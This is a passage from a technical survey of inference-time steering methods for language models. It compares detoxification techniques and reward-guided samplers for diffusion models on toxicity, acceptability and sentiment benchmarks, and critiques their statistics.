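| SASA, 100 | 0.146 | 7.34 | 0.528 | 7.03 |
| SASA, 500 | 0.101 | 7.59 | 0.426 | 7.20 |

The fair way to compare RAD and SASA is at equal perplexity. SASA looks better everywhere at equal strengths, but the two strengths multiply different quantities. At equal perplexity, RAD does better on non-toxic prompts. It reaches a toxicity of about 0.145 at a perplexity of 6.4, while SASA needs 7.3. On challenging prompts, SASA does better only at its strongest settings.

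SASA's clearer advantage is speed. The full run took 3.1 hours with SASA, 5.6 with RAD and 2.9 without steering, although Ko and colleagues ran RAD without reusing earlier computations, which makes it faster. SASA also worked better on a model that had already had safety training. With Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, expected maximum toxicity on the challenging prompts fell by 68%, from 0.727 to 0.234, compared with 51% for Llama-2. Ko and colleagues think that safety training makes toxicity easier to detect from the hidden states, but the two models differ in other ways that could also explain the result.

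### Editing hidden states again

SASA reads the hidden states but changes only the token probabilities. ArgRE (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Autoregressive Reward Guided Representation Editing*) changes the states themselves, as PPLM does, but with far less computation. It starts from 2,000 pairs of texts, one toxic and one not. For each pair, it subtracts the hidden state at the end of the toxic text from the one at the end of the non-toxic text. It then uses the main direction of these differences, d, as the direction from toxic to non-toxic.

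Two thousand pairs is a small training set for a reward model, so ArgRE creates more examples. It adds seven evenly spaced points along d between the hidden states of each pair, then trains a small two-layer network to give each point a higher reward than its more toxic neighbour. In a test with Llama 7B, ArgRE without these extra points did slightly worse than GenARM, a rival method with a learned reward model. With one extra point per pair, ArgRE did better than GenARM.

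During generation, ArgRE computes the reward r(h) of each new hidden state h and compares it with r̄, the average for non-toxic text. It then makes the change

h ← h + max(0, r̄ − r(h)) · d / β

so a state that is already safe stays where it is, and a bad one moves further. Five small gradient steps follow. These run only through the two-layer network, whereas PPLM's run through the whole language model. On Llama 30B, generating 128 tokens took 9.3 seconds, compared with 8.1 without steering and 18.9 with GenARM.

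The toxicity test covered eight models on the challenging prompts, with Detoxify scoring the outputs, so the results can't be compared with SASA's. Scores are average toxicity from 0 to 100, and each base model computes the perplexity of its own steered text.

| Base model | Toxicity, unsteered | Toxicity, ArgRE | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, ArgRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 48.0 | 18.5 | 9.0 | 12.8 |
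| OPT 6.7B | 45.5 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 17.0 |
| Llama 7B | 43.3 | 18.1 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Llama 30B | 41.7 | 17.7 | 6.4 | 11.4 |

Xiao and colleagues report that toxicity fell by an average of 62% across the eight models. OPT's 87% reduction raises that average, and the other seven lie between 57% and 62%. On Llama 7B, GenARM reached a toxicity of 23.9 and a perplexity of 14.8, both worse than ArgRE's. ArgRE barely changed average accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks. As with SASA, diversity was not measured.

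The non-toxic texts in the training pairs are Wikipedia passages, and the toxic ones are continuations that PPLM generated, so d may partly represent the shift from machine-written text to encyclopedia prose. Repeating the procedure with toxic and non-toxic comments from the same forum would show how much this matters.

### Steering by word counts

Troshin and colleagues found that the usual rewards have a simple structure, which raises the possibility of giving each token one fixed score, regardless of context. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents SWAI, a method that does this without training any model. SWAI counts how often each token occurs in toxic and non-toxic text, takes the difference in log-odds, and divides it by the standard error. If a token occurs 300 times in a million toxic tokens and 100 times in a million non-toxic ones, the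 difference is about 1.1 and the score is 9.5. With counts of 3 and 1, the difference is the same but the score is only 0.95, so chance differences in the counts of rare tokens have little influence. The actual calculation also smooths the counts.

At each step, SWAI takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the half with the highest scores. This multiplies the probability of each favoured token relative to the others by about 4.5. SWAI only boosts tokens that were already plausible, which should protect fluency.

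Swear words rank high in the toxic list, but so do "you", "I", "her" and the opening quotation mark. The non-toxic list includes "government", "million" and "company", so the table partly captures the difference between conversation and news. "Women" and "black" are also among the 50 most "toxic" tokens, so steering towards non-toxic text with this table would tend to make those words rarer.

In the toxicity test, base Llama models had to produce toxic text in some cases and non-toxic text in others, and GPT-4o judged whether they had done so. SWAI's accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 76.9% for DExperts, 52.6% for GeDi and 50.3% for a written instruction. Of the SWAI texts that GPT-4o judged toxic, 97.6% were meant to be, but SWAI produced toxic text in only 38.5% of the cases where it was supposed to.

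These rows don't seem to come from the same test. The instruction's figures imply that half the requests were for toxic text, while SWAI's imply that about a third were. If a third is right, a model that never wrote anything toxic would be correct about 65% of the time. An and colleagues also list F1 scores of 0.585 for DExperts and 0.552 for SWAI. SWAI's score follows from its precision and recall, but DExperts' score doesn't, perhaps because it is an average over both classes. The experiment shows that word counts can push a model towards toxic text, but it can't show which of SWAI and DExperts works better. An and colleagues don't report perplexity or diversity for the toxicity task.

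### What control costs in fluency

All these methods have a strength setting, and raising it usually lowers toxicity and raises perplexity. A worse method can therefore get a lower toxicity score by steering harder, so a single pair of toxicity and perplexity scores is little help in judging a method. Troshin and colleagues plot toxicity against perplexity at many strengths, which is much more informative. Raising the strength too far can also worsen the target score. When An and colleagues used SWAI to control reading level, accuracy rose from 64.7% with a bias of 1.0 to 84.5% with 1.5, then fell at 2.0 and 2.5.

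Crude additions to a steering method can make the text less fluent. When Ko and colleagues combined SASA with a ban on 403 offensive words, expected maximum toxicity on the challenging prompts fell from 0.426 to 0.178, but perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7. A ban removes a word even where the rest of the sentence was leading up to it, so the model has to continue with something that fits less well.

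The curves are comparable only within one experiment. Liu et al. and Ko et al. both ran unsteered GPT-2 Large on the same 10,000 prompts, but Liu et al. measured an expected maximum toxicity of 0.527 and Ko et al. measured 0.327. Changes to Perspective probably explain most of the difference in toxicity. The perplexities were 25.5 and 6.6 respectively, although both teams scored the text with GPT-2 XL, so they must have computed perplexity differently. Ko et al. print DExperts' old perplexity of 32.4 in the same table as SASA's new figures of 7.5 to 12.1, but this comparison can't show that SASA is more fluent.

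Perplexity can also understate or overstate a loss of fluency, compared with human judgments. It did not reflect the drop in fluency that judges noticed in PPLM's text. With DExperts, perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.4, but crowd workers found the steered text as fluent as GPT-2's. They also judged it less toxic than GPT-2's more often than the reverse, by 10 percentage points. Distinct-2 is not a substitute measure of fluency, because jumbled text can contain many different word pairs. When PPLM steered GPT-2 Large towards positive sentiment, distinct-2 was 0.86, slightly above the unsteered model's, while perplexity was nearly five times as high.

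The main experiments with PPLM, DExperts, SASA and ArgRE did not use an acceptability classifier, either as a reward or to assess quality. Acceptability has occasionally been part of a selection score, as it was for one team in the Russian detoxification competition. One likely reason the main experiments left it out is that left-to-right models rarely need help with grammar, whereas a diffusion model such as MDLM has far more room for improvement.

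## How are diffusion language models steered towards these targets?

At every step, a masked diffusion model predicts all the remaining blanks, which gives a rough draft of the whole text. An ordinary classifier can score that draft, so researchers usually don't need the specially trained predictors that RAD and FUDGE require. Most steering methods for these models generate several texts in parallel and, partway through, copy those whose drafts score well and drop others.

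### How the three rewards came together

The prompts are older than the set of rewards. In 2022, Han, Kumar and Tsvetkov tested their diffusion model SSD-LM on 15 short openings, including "Once upon a time", "The book", "The lake" and "The year is 1910." Another, "The chicken", had already appeared in PPLM's sentiment tests. The same prompts can be used with any reward. Most later papers generate 20 continuations of each, for a total of 300 texts.

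In January 2025, Singhal and colleagues used these prompts to test a method called Feynman–Kac (FK) steering. They chose acceptability as a reward because diffusion models wrote less fluently than left-to-right models. They chose toxicity because unsteered models rarely produce it, which makes it a hard test for a sampler. The toxicity reward steers towards toxic text, so a higher toxicity rate in the results below means a method worked better, except in one detoxification test.

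In July 2025, Dang and colleagues kept both classifiers and added the sentiment classifier from *TweetEval*. They adapted the FK steering code to run their baselines. In November, Lee and colleagues used all three classifiers and a perplexity reward. Researchers seem to have arrived at this set more by sharing prompts and code than by arguing that the three properties belong together.

### FK steering, step by step

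Feynman–Kac formulas are a tool from probability theory for reweighting random paths. In FK steering, the paths are the successive states of a text, from all blanks to the finished version. The method carries k particles forward and repeats four operations:

1. **Propose.** The base model fills in some of the blanks in each particle, without regard to the reward.
2. **Estimate.** The sampler completes each particle with the model's current predictions, and the classifier scores these drafts. With MDLM, Singhal and colleagues draw four drafts per particle and average their scores.
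3. **Weight.** Each particle gets a weight that depends on how much its estimated score has changed.
4. **Resample.** The sampler draws k particles from the current k, with replacement and in proportion to their weights.

If r̂ is a particle's estimated score before the new tokens and r̂′ is its score afterwards, the weight is

exp(λ · (r̂′ − r̂))

where λ is the steering strength. Singhal and colleagues call this rule the difference potential, a potential being any function that turns scores into weights. Here is one invented round with four particles, λ = 10 and a toxicity probability as the reward. All four started the round with an estimate of 0.05.

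| Particle | New estimate | Weight | Chance per draw | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 12.18 | 78% | 3.13 |
| B | 0.10 | 1.65 | 11% | 0.42 |
| C | 0.05 | 1.00 | 6% | 0.26 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.74 | 5% | 0.19 |

Particle A probably takes three of the four places, although its draft is still more likely to be harmless than toxic. Its copies then diverge because the model fills in their remaining blanks independently.

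Rewarding each change in the score favours a high final score because the changes add up to the overall change. Suppose the estimate for one text goes from 0.05 to 0.30, drops to 0.25 and ends at 0.90. The three weights are exp(2.5), exp(−0.5) and exp(6.5). Their product is exp(8.5), or exp(10 × (0.90 − 0.05)), because the two intermediate estimates cancel out. Every particle starts as the same row of blanks, so all of them share the starting value of 0.05 and it does not affect their relative weights. That leaves exp(10 × 0.90), the factor by which the tilted distribution multiplies the base model's probability.

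Poor intermediate estimates waste particles but don't change the target, as with Zhao and colleagues' twist functions, because the true reward replaces the estimate at the last step. Four or eight particles may be far too few to reach that target. In the text experiments, the sampler also returns only the highest-scoring final particle, which pushes the output towards higher scores than the tilt alone would.

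Other potentials have the same product. The max potential weights a particle by its highest reward estimate so far and corrects for this at the end. On images, it gave better results but less varied particles than the difference potential, which gives no extra weight to a particle that has already reached the maximum score. Singhal and colleagues used the difference potential for all their text experiments.

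The sampler resamples every 20 steps, because the text hardly changes between steps and resampling at each one would be wasteful. MDLM takes 1,000 steps to fill its block of 1,024 tokens, so about 20 new tokens appear between rounds of resampling. On average, only about one of them is among the 50 tokens that count in the evaluation.

### What FK steering achieved

Singhal and colleagues compared FK steering with best-of-n on MDLM, using λ = 10 throughout. They did not test the acceptability reward with eight particles.

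| Method | Acceptable, acceptability reward | Toxic, toxicity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 28.9% | 0.3% |
| Best-of-4 | 59.4% | 2.2% |
| Best-of-8 | 73.1% | 3.7% |
| FK steering, 4 particles | 69.8% | 23.0% |
| FK steering, 8 particles | – | 53.4% |

For acceptability, FK steering with four particles scores between best-of-4 and best-of-8. It needs 4,000 calls to MDLM and 800 to the classifier, compared with 8,000 and eight for best-of-8. If both kinds of call take equal computation, FK steering gets most of the benefit of best-of-8 for about 60% of the computation.

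For toxicity, FK steering works much better than best-of-8. Best-of-8 succeeds only if one of eight independent texts turns out toxic, whereas FK steering can copy a draft that scores slightly higher than the others and select for a further small improvement in the next round. Toxicity may also be easier to detect early, since MDLM can't change a token it has placed, and one insult may be enough to make the whole text toxic.

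Two rewards for low perplexity raised acceptability much less. The more effective one, based on GPT-2, brought it to only 39.8% with four particles.

FK steering also worked on SSD-LM, though best-of-n was more competitive there. With the acceptability reward, FK steering with four particles reached 95.7% acceptability, compared with 93.8% for best-of-4 and 97.2% for best-of-8. Singhal and colleagues write that FK steering on this model beat best-of-n with twice as many samples, but their table supports this for only one of the three quality rewards, and by a small margin. Selection helped more than extra denoising. Running SSD-LM for ten times as many steps raised acceptability only from 68.3% to 76.6%.

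SSD-LM represents words as lists of numbers that can change gradually, so a sampler can also follow the classifier's gradient, as PPLM does. Gradient steering made 22.3% of SSD-LM's texts toxic but raised perplexity from 23.2 to 40.3. FK steering with eight particles made 25.0% toxic, with a perplexity of 23.9. It needs only the classifier's score, so it also works with rewards that have no usable gradient.

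Better estimates of the final reward helped with both models. For SSD-LM, Singhal and colleagues added noise to 26,000 toxic and 26,000 non-toxic web texts and had the model predict the originals. They then fine-tuned the toxicity classifier to tell from each prediction whether the original was toxic. With eight particles, the toxicity rate rose from 25.0% to 39.0%. Adding gradients from the fine-tuned classifier raised it to 55.6% with only four particles, but perplexity rose to 36.0.

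For MDLM, scoring 16 drafts per particle instead of four raised the toxicity rate with eight particles from 53.4% to 64.7%. It also raised the number of classifier calls for each returned text from 1,600 to 6,400, in addition to 8,000 calls to MDLM.

### Running the whole generation again

FK steering makes a single pass from blanks to text, so if it drops a particle because of a misleading draft, it can't recover that text. Dang and colleagues address this with PG-DLM, which makes several passes and keeps one complete generation from each. PG stands for particle Gibbs, a statistical method from 2010.

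PG-DLM first generates one text without steering and records every intermediate state. In the next pass, one of the k particles replays this recording while the others generate new text. The sampler weights all of them as in FK steering. The new particles can copy the replayed one at any step and continue differently, but the sampler always keeps the replayed one to the end. It then picks one of the k finished texts at random, strongly favouring high rewards, and replays the recording of that text in another pass.

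In theory, if the estimates of the final reward are exact, the output approaches the tilted distribution as the number of passes grows, even with only two particles. FK steering has the same guarantee only as the number of particles grows. However, the published pseudocode resamples by reward at the last step and then applies the full reward again when it picks the new reference. Implemented as written, this would make the tilt about twice as strong as intended.

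Dang and colleagues ran their main tests of the three rewards with one steered pass, because they judged these tasks too easy for more passes to help. With one pass, PG-DLM is FK steering with one particle reserved for an unsteered text. The tests also compared random drafts, which draw a token for each blank according to the model's predictions, with beam drafts, which use the most likely tokens. Some runs replaced MDLM's usual procedure with ReMDM, which can correct mistakes by blanking out tokens it has already placed. These are the acceptability rates on MDLM, by total number of particles.

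| Method | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 71.3% | 96.9% | 95.8% |
| FK steering, random drafts | 48.4% | 76.2% | 83.1% |
| FK steering, beam drafts | 66.6% | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| FK steering, beam drafts, ReMDM | 91.7% | 97.8% | 97.5% |
| PG-DLM, random drafts | 29.8% | 80.0% | 89.4% |
| PG-DLM, beam drafts | 37.3% | 88.0% | 96.8% |
| PG-DLM, beam drafts, ReMDM | 77.3% | 97.3% | 99.1% |

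With random drafts, FK steering did worse than best-of-n at every budget, although it had beaten best-of-4 in the original experiments. The two teams used different numbers of steps and perhaps other settings, since best-of-4 scored 71.3% in the new experiments and 59.4% in the original ones. FK steering probably did poorly because random drafts are jumbled. The model predicts each blank separately, so two neighbouring blanks may get words that fit the context but not each other. A classifier will rate many such drafts unacceptable even if the finished text would have been fine, and the sampler then copies and drops particles almost at random. Beam drafts are usually more coherent, and switching to them removed most of the gap between FK steering and best-of-n.

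How the sampler drafts its guess at the ending also mattered for toxicity. With 16 particles, PG-DLM produced toxic text 26.8% of the time with random drafts and 78.8% with beam drafts, compared with 11.4% for best-of-16. Changing the drafting method therefore made more difference than most changes to the sampling algorithm.

PG-DLM did badly with four particles. Its acceptability rate with random drafts, 29.8%, is close to the rate Singhal and colleagues measured for unsteered MDLM. Dang and colleagues attribute this to reserving one particle for the reference, but losing one of four seems too small a change to explain the whole drop from 48.4%. With 64 particles, PG-DLM mostly matched or beat FK steering.

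PG-DLM's main idea is to make repeated passes. These comparisons don't test that, but an appendix does, using MDLM and texts of 128 tokens. Each group of rows below has the same total number of particles.

| Passes × particles | Acceptable | Toxic | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 87.3% | 81.3% | 97.7% |
| 2 × 8 | 87.0% | 73.7% | 99.0% |
| 4 × 4 | 89.7% | 59.0% | 98.0% |
| 8 × 2 | 79.0% | 15.7% | 82.7% |
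| 1 × 64 | 85.7% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| 2 × 32 | 79.7% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| 4 × 16 | 86.3% | 97.7% | 99.7% |
| 8 × 8 | 88.7% | 97.7% | 98.7% |

With 16 particles in total, splitting them into more passes sharply lowered the toxicity rate. In a pass with two particles, only one generates new text, so there is little to choose from. With 64 in total, the number of passes hardly affected toxicity or sentiment, and acceptability varied without a clear pattern.

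The better evidence for repeated passes comes from school arithmetic problems, where Dang and colleagues also let the sampler stop early once a text scored above a threshold. LLaDA then solved 90.07% of the problems with an average of 2.9 particles, compared with 88.55% for FK steering with four. Easy problems needed only one attempt, which left more computation for hard ones. The same stopping rule could work with the three classifiers, but the published results for those classifiers don't include it.

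### Blanking out words and redrawing them

Lee and colleagues revise the text in the middle of a generation. Their method, IterRef, pauses at chosen steps, blanks out some of the tokens already in place, and lets the base model fill them in again. It then compares the estimated reward of the new version, r̂′, with that of the old one, r̂, and accepts the new version with probability

min(1, exp((r̂′ − r̂)/β))

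An improvement is always accepted. With β = 0.1, the value used in these experiments, a drop from 0.40 to 0.35 is accepted 61% of the time and a drop from 0.40 to 0.10 only 5% of the time. After several rounds, generation continues as usual.

Sometimes accepting a lower score keeps the sampler from simply climbing to the nearest high score. Lee and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the text at each stage follows the tilted distribution for that stage. The proof assumes that the base model can reverse the blanking exactly. In practice, a trained model does this only approximately, and the estimates of the final reward are approximate too.

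IterRef did very well on MDLM when judged by the steering classifiers. With a compute budget equal to two unsteered generations, it did better on sentiment, acceptability and perplexity than best-of-n, FK steering, SVDD and Search-over-Path did with a budget of 32. On toxicity, it needed a budget of four to match FK steering's result with 32. Lee and colleagues left PG-DLM out of the comparison because their own version gave results far from the published ones.

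On LLaDA, IterRef reached up to twice the toxicity of other methods at equal compute, but best-of-n improved acceptability more. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because LLaDA already writes well-formed text, so corrections based on unstable drafts help less.

IterRef can draw several new versions in each round, so a fixed amount of computation can go to more versions per round or to more rounds. On LLaDA, with 32 versions in total, one round of 32 produced toxic text 3.3% of the time, eight rounds of four 54.0%, and 32 rounds of one 34.3%. The published formulas explain why the single round failed. They give every version in a round the same chance of selection, whatever its reward, so drawing 32 versions is no better than drawing one. But the formulas can't explain why eight rounds of four beat 32 rounds of one. In another passage, Lee and colleagues describe the selection as weighted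 by reward, which may be closer to what their program does.

The timing of the revisions also matters. The next test on MDLM compared applying all of them at one point in the generation with spreading them evenly, using the same total compute.

| Share of steps remaining | Toxic | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.0% | 23.3% |
| 70% | 13.0% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 16.3% | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21.0% | 66.3% |
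| 10% | 37.6% | 87.0% |
| Spread evenly | 65.0% | 83.0% |

Early revisions did little to improve either reward. Most of the text is still blank at that stage, so the drafts are a poor guide to the final text. In image diffusion models, by contrast, the early steps determine much of the content.

Acceptability increased most when all the revisions came late in generation, whereas toxicity increased most when they were spread throughout. This may be because late revisions can repair grammar by changing a few words, while making a text toxic may require a different subject or speaker, which is harder to introduce once most of the words are set.

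### Steering away from toxicity

Lee and colleagues also ran one test of steering away from toxicity. They took the 15 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts that a toxicity classifier scored as most toxic. LLaDA generated 20 continuations of each, 300 in all, with the probability of the non-toxic label as the reward. They then measured the share of continuations that a classifier labelled toxic.

IterRef brought this share below 10% (of 300 texts) once it had four times the computation of an unsteered generation. With at least that much computation, it produced less toxic text than all the rival methods, but with less, it had no clear advantage. It could also reach a given level of toxicity with as little as an eighth of the computation the rivals needed.

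IterRef often lowered the toxicity score by completing the sentence as if quoting someone else. This can be an improvement, since reporting an insult differs from making one. But the offensive opening is still there, and the new ending may attribute it to a speaker who never said it. The classifier's score can't show whether the text is for a novel, where this would be harmless, or a news summary, where it would be a fabricated quotation.

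The result is encouraging for such hostile prompts, but it comes from only 15 of them, and Lee and colleagues report neither perplexity nor human ratings for these continuations.

### Proposing better next steps

All the methods above let the base model propose text without regard to the reward and then select what to keep. When fewer than 1% of unsteered texts are toxic, most of those proposals are useless. *Inference-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Models via Importance Weighting* (Ou, Pani and Li, 2025) focuses on improving the proposals.

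For a particle in state s, the best proposal multiplies the base model's probability of each next state s′ by exp(λ · r̂(s′)) and rescales the products so that they sum to one. The particle then gets the same weight whichever next state is drawn. Computing this proposal exactly is far too slow because it requires scoring every possible next state at every step, so Ou and colleagues try two approximations.

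One method uses the classifier's gradient to estimate how much each possible token in each blank would raise the reward, treating tokens as if they could change gradually. A single gradient calculation covers the whole vocabulary, but the estimates are only accurate for small changes, and replacing a blank with a word is a large one. The method also requires a reward that has a gradient.

The other trains a second network to make the proposals. The ideal proposal gives equal weights, so Ou and colleagues train the network to make the logarithms of the weights vary as little as possible. This training needs no examples of ideal proposals.

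With either approximation, the sampler has to correct for the changed probabilities by multiplying each weight by the base model's probability of the step divided by the proposal's probability. If the proposal makes a step four times as likely as under the base model, the weight is multiplied by a quarter. Without this correction, the reward would count twice, once in the proposal and again in the weight.

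Ou and colleagues tested these ideas on MDLM with the toxicity reward, generating 300 texts of 100 tokens in 100 steps.

| Particles | Method | Toxic | Perplexity | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsteered | 0.8% | 121.1 | 0.56 |
| 1 | Gradient proposals | 58.0% | 216.7 | 0.58 |
| 1 | Learned proposals | 63.7% | 131.9 | 0.53 |
| 8 | Best-of-8 | 6.3% | 127.4 | 0.56 |
| 8 | Base-model proposals | 26.7% | 132.3 | 0.57 |
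| 8 | Gradient proposals | 95.0% | 132.1 | 0.57 |
| 8 | Learned proposals | 100.0% | 147.6 | 0.44 |

A single text written with learned proposals was more than twice as likely to be toxic as the output of eight particles with ordinary proposals. Gradient proposals did almost as well but made single texts much less fluent. With eight particles, perplexity fell back to 132, probably because the correction lowered the weight of steps to which the base model gave low probability.

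The three particle methods differ only in their proposals. If they target the same tilted distribution, their toxicity rates should agree given enough particles. With eight particles, the rates are 26.7%, 95.0% and 100.0%, so eight is too few for at least one method. The version that uses the base model as its proposal probably falls short because it seldom generates toxic text for resampling to copy.

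Learned proposals reduced the variety of words, lowering distinct-1 from 0.56 to 0.44. Ou and colleagues saw a similar loss of variety in simpler experiments, which they attribute to excessive optimisation of the reward. Learned proposals also require training a new network for every reward, which gives up much of the convenience of test-time steering. Ou and colleagues describe the network as another way to fine-tune a diffusion model. Gradient proposals avoid this training and kept distinct-1 at 0.57, so they may be the better choice when the reward allows them.

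### Trying several next steps for each particle

Yadala Chanchu and colleagues improve the proposals without gradients or training. In nested sequential Monte Carlo, each particle draws several candidate next steps from the base model, eight in the main experiments. The sampler estimates each candidate's final reward and picks one candidate at random in proportion to its weight. The particle's weight is the average of all the candidates' weights. FK steering weights a particle by a single next step, which may be unusually good or bad, so the average is a steadier guide to where the particle is likely to lead.

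A variant called fully adapted nested SMC evaluates the candidates before selecting which particles to copy. If a particle is promising enough to get three copies, each copy can take a different candidate. This keeps more variety than making three identical copies.

The base model must predict the missing words separately for each candidate, so eight candidates take roughly eight times as many model calls as one. Ordinary FK steering would need many more particles for a comparison at equal compute.

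Yadala Chanchu and colleagues also correct an error in an algorithm presented as "nested SMC" in a 2025 tutorial by Uehara and colleagues. The algorithm weights a candidate by its estimated value, meaning its expected exponentiated reward, without dividing by the value of the state it came from. The intermediate values then fail to cancel. For example, two hypothetical texts that both start with a value of 1 and end with a value of 4 can receive different total weights because their values differed in between.

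| Text | Values after each step | Product of ratios | Product of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising early | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Promising late | 1, 1, 4 | 4 | 4 |

The two texts have the same final reward, so both should get a factor of 4. The faulty rule instead gives the text that looked promising early 16 times the weight of the other, and adding particles doesn't remove this bias. FK steering never had this problem because its difference potential includes the division.

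On MDLM with the toxicity reward, using four particles and eight candidates per particle, nested SMC made 39% of texts toxic and its fully adapted version made 40% toxic. Ordinary SMC, which is FK steering with base-model proposals, made 25% toxic. With a perplexity reward, perplexity was 42.3 for nested SMC, 42.9 for the fully adapted version and 49.0 for ordinary SMC.

The baselines in this comparison may come from an earlier paper by Singhal and colleagues. The unsteered and best-of-n figures, and the perplexity of 49.0 for ordinary SMC, are identical to those in that paper, which evaluated 50-token texts generated in 1,000 steps. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues describe 100-token texts generated in 50 steps, and new runs with such different settings would be very unlikely to give the same numbers. If the baselines do come from the earlier paper, some of the improvement could be due to the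 difference in settings.

Another experiment, with eight particles and eight candidates, varies how much of the text the classifier scores. Its figures for ordinary SMC don't match any in the earlier paper.

| Tokens scored | Ordinary SMC | Nested SMC | Fully adapted nested SMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 70% | 68% |
| 100 | 40% | 50% | 51% |
| 300 | 29% | 30% | 47% |

Nested SMC beat ordinary SMC by 10 points or more at the two shorter lengths, but its advantage almost disappeared at 300 tokens. Only the fully adapted version kept a clear lead there, perhaps because longer texts give a sampler more chances to lose variety by making identical copies.

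## What can results on these three targets show about a steering method?

Yadala Chanchu and colleagues value toxicity and perplexity steering as "controlled environments" for studying how samplers behave, and the three classifier rewards suit that purpose. The classifiers are free and always give the same text the same score, so other teams can repeat an experiment. One run needs only a small base model and a few hundred short texts. The targets also range from common to rare. Roughly one in four texts from MDLM is acceptable, one in nine is positive and one in 200 is toxic.

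Researchers can use these targets to see the effect of changing one part of a sampler. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues found that doubling the number of particles from four to eight raised the toxicity rate of ordinary SMC from 25% to 57%. With eight particles, nested SMC rose from 57% with one candidate per particle to 71% with eight, and did not improve beyond that. The toxicity reward also helped expose the weighting error in the earlier tutorial, because the average estimated reward rises during generation with the correct weights but not with the faulty ones.

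In *ILRR*, Avrahami and Nachmani (2026) defend toxicity as a test of whether a method can reach ideas that the base model rarely expresses. Their method moves the model's hidden states towards those of a reference text with the wanted property, without using a classifier during generation. Because the target is shared, they can compare their method with reward-based samplers by reusing baseline figures from Dang and colleagues.

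### How much does the base rate explain?

If a single text meets the target with probability p, at least one of n independent texts does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so p alone should predict the success rate of best-of-n. We can calculate p for each target from Dang and colleagues' best-of-4 results on MDLM and use it to predict the results for larger n.

| Target | Implied p | Best-of-16, predicted | Reported | Best-of-64, predicted | Reported |
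|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 26.8% | 99.3% | 96.9% | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Positive | 10.8% | 83.9% | 79.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Toxic | 0.48% | 7.4% | 11.4% | 26.4% | 33.8% |

The formula predicts the order and the rough size correctly. Its errors for toxicity could be due to chance, since the best-of-4 rate of 1.9% is about 17 texts out of 900, if each of the three runs produced 300. If we calculate p from the best-of-16 rate instead, we get 0.75%, and the formula predicts 38.4% for best-of-64, which is now slightly too high. Ou and colleagues' figures fit the formula even better. From their single-text toxicity rate of 0.8%, it predicts 6.2% for best-of-8, and they measured 6.3%.

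Singhal and colleagues' acceptability results fit the predictions much worse. In their results, 28.9% of single texts were acceptable, which predicts 74.4% for best-of-4 and 93.5% for best-of-8, but the actual rates were 59.4% and 73.1%.

The likely reason is that some openings are harder than others. Suppose one opening leads to acceptable text 50% of the time and another only 4%, an average of 27%. Best-of-16 then succeeds almost always on the first but only 48% of the time on the second, for an overall rate of 74%. If both openings had a rate of 27%, the overall rate would be 99%.

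One can estimate how much the openings differ by assuming that their rates follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for proportions. Singhal and colleagues' rates for single texts and best-of-4 determine the curve, which predicts 72.9% for best-of-8. The measured rate was 73.1%, but a match this close is partly luck, because each figure comes from only a few hundred texts. The fitted curve implies a correlation of about 0.27 between the outcomes of two texts with the same opening.

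The base rate explains less about methods that intervene during generation. With 16 particles and beam drafts, PG-DLM made 94.4% of texts positive but only 88.0% acceptable, although positive texts are much rarer without steering. By the same formula, best-of-n would need fewer than 10 independent texts to match PG-DLM's rate for acceptability, about 30 for sentiment and more than 200 for toxicity. Using 16 particles was therefore less effective than drawing 16 independent texts for acceptability, the most common target, but as effective as drawing over 12 times as many for toxicity, the rarest. A success rate doesn't show this difference unless it is reported with the matching best-of-n figure.

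### Little room at the top

At 64 particles, every method in Dang and colleagues' sentiment test on MDLM scored between 98.9% and 99.6%. The highest and lowest scores differed by two texts in 300, and best-of-n tied for the highest.

Toxicity is close to saturation only at large budgets, although Dang and colleagues describe all three tasks as close to saturation. With 16 particles on MDLM, PG-DLM made from 26.8% to 91.1% of texts toxic, depending on its settings. Researchers can keep the toxicity test useful by using a small budget or by reporting how much computation each method needs to reach a fixed toxicity rate.

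The arithmetic problems Dang and colleagues used, from a set called GSM8K, left more room for improvement. A separate model trained to judge mathematical reasoning supplied the reward, but they measured success by whether the final answer was correct. A sampler that raised the reward without producing more correct answers would therefore not have scored any better.

PG-DLM beat FK steering by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points with a fixed number of passes, and by 1.1 to 2.8 points when it could stop early. With early stopping and a budget of four particles, the gap was 1.5 points, or 20 of the test set's 1,319 problems. Chance could produce a gap of that size in one comparison, but the early-stopping version was ahead at every budget tested.

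### Three hundred texts from fifteen prompts

For n independent texts with a true success rate p, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 300 texts, it is about 1 percentage point at a rate of 97% and 2.9 points at 50%. The difference between two methods has a larger standard error than either rate, so near 50% the methods need to differ by about 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues used 150 texts per setting, so the difference between 39% for nested SMC and 40% for its fully adapted version is only one or two texts.

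These calculations assume that the texts are independent, but the usual 300 texts are 20 continuations of each of 15 openings. If "The chicken" tends to lead to restaurant reviews, that tendency affects all 20 of its continuations. Extra continuations then give more information about that opening but little about how the method would do on others.

The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of texts per prompt and ρ is the correlation between texts that share a prompt. With 20 texts per prompt and the correlation of 0.27 estimated above, the factor is 6.2, so the 300 texts give about as much information as 48 independent ones. For the unsteered acceptability rate of 28.9%, the standard error rises from 2.6 to 6.5 percentage points.

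Corrections this large are not unusual. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluation results, cites Miller's finding in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated sampling of the same item.

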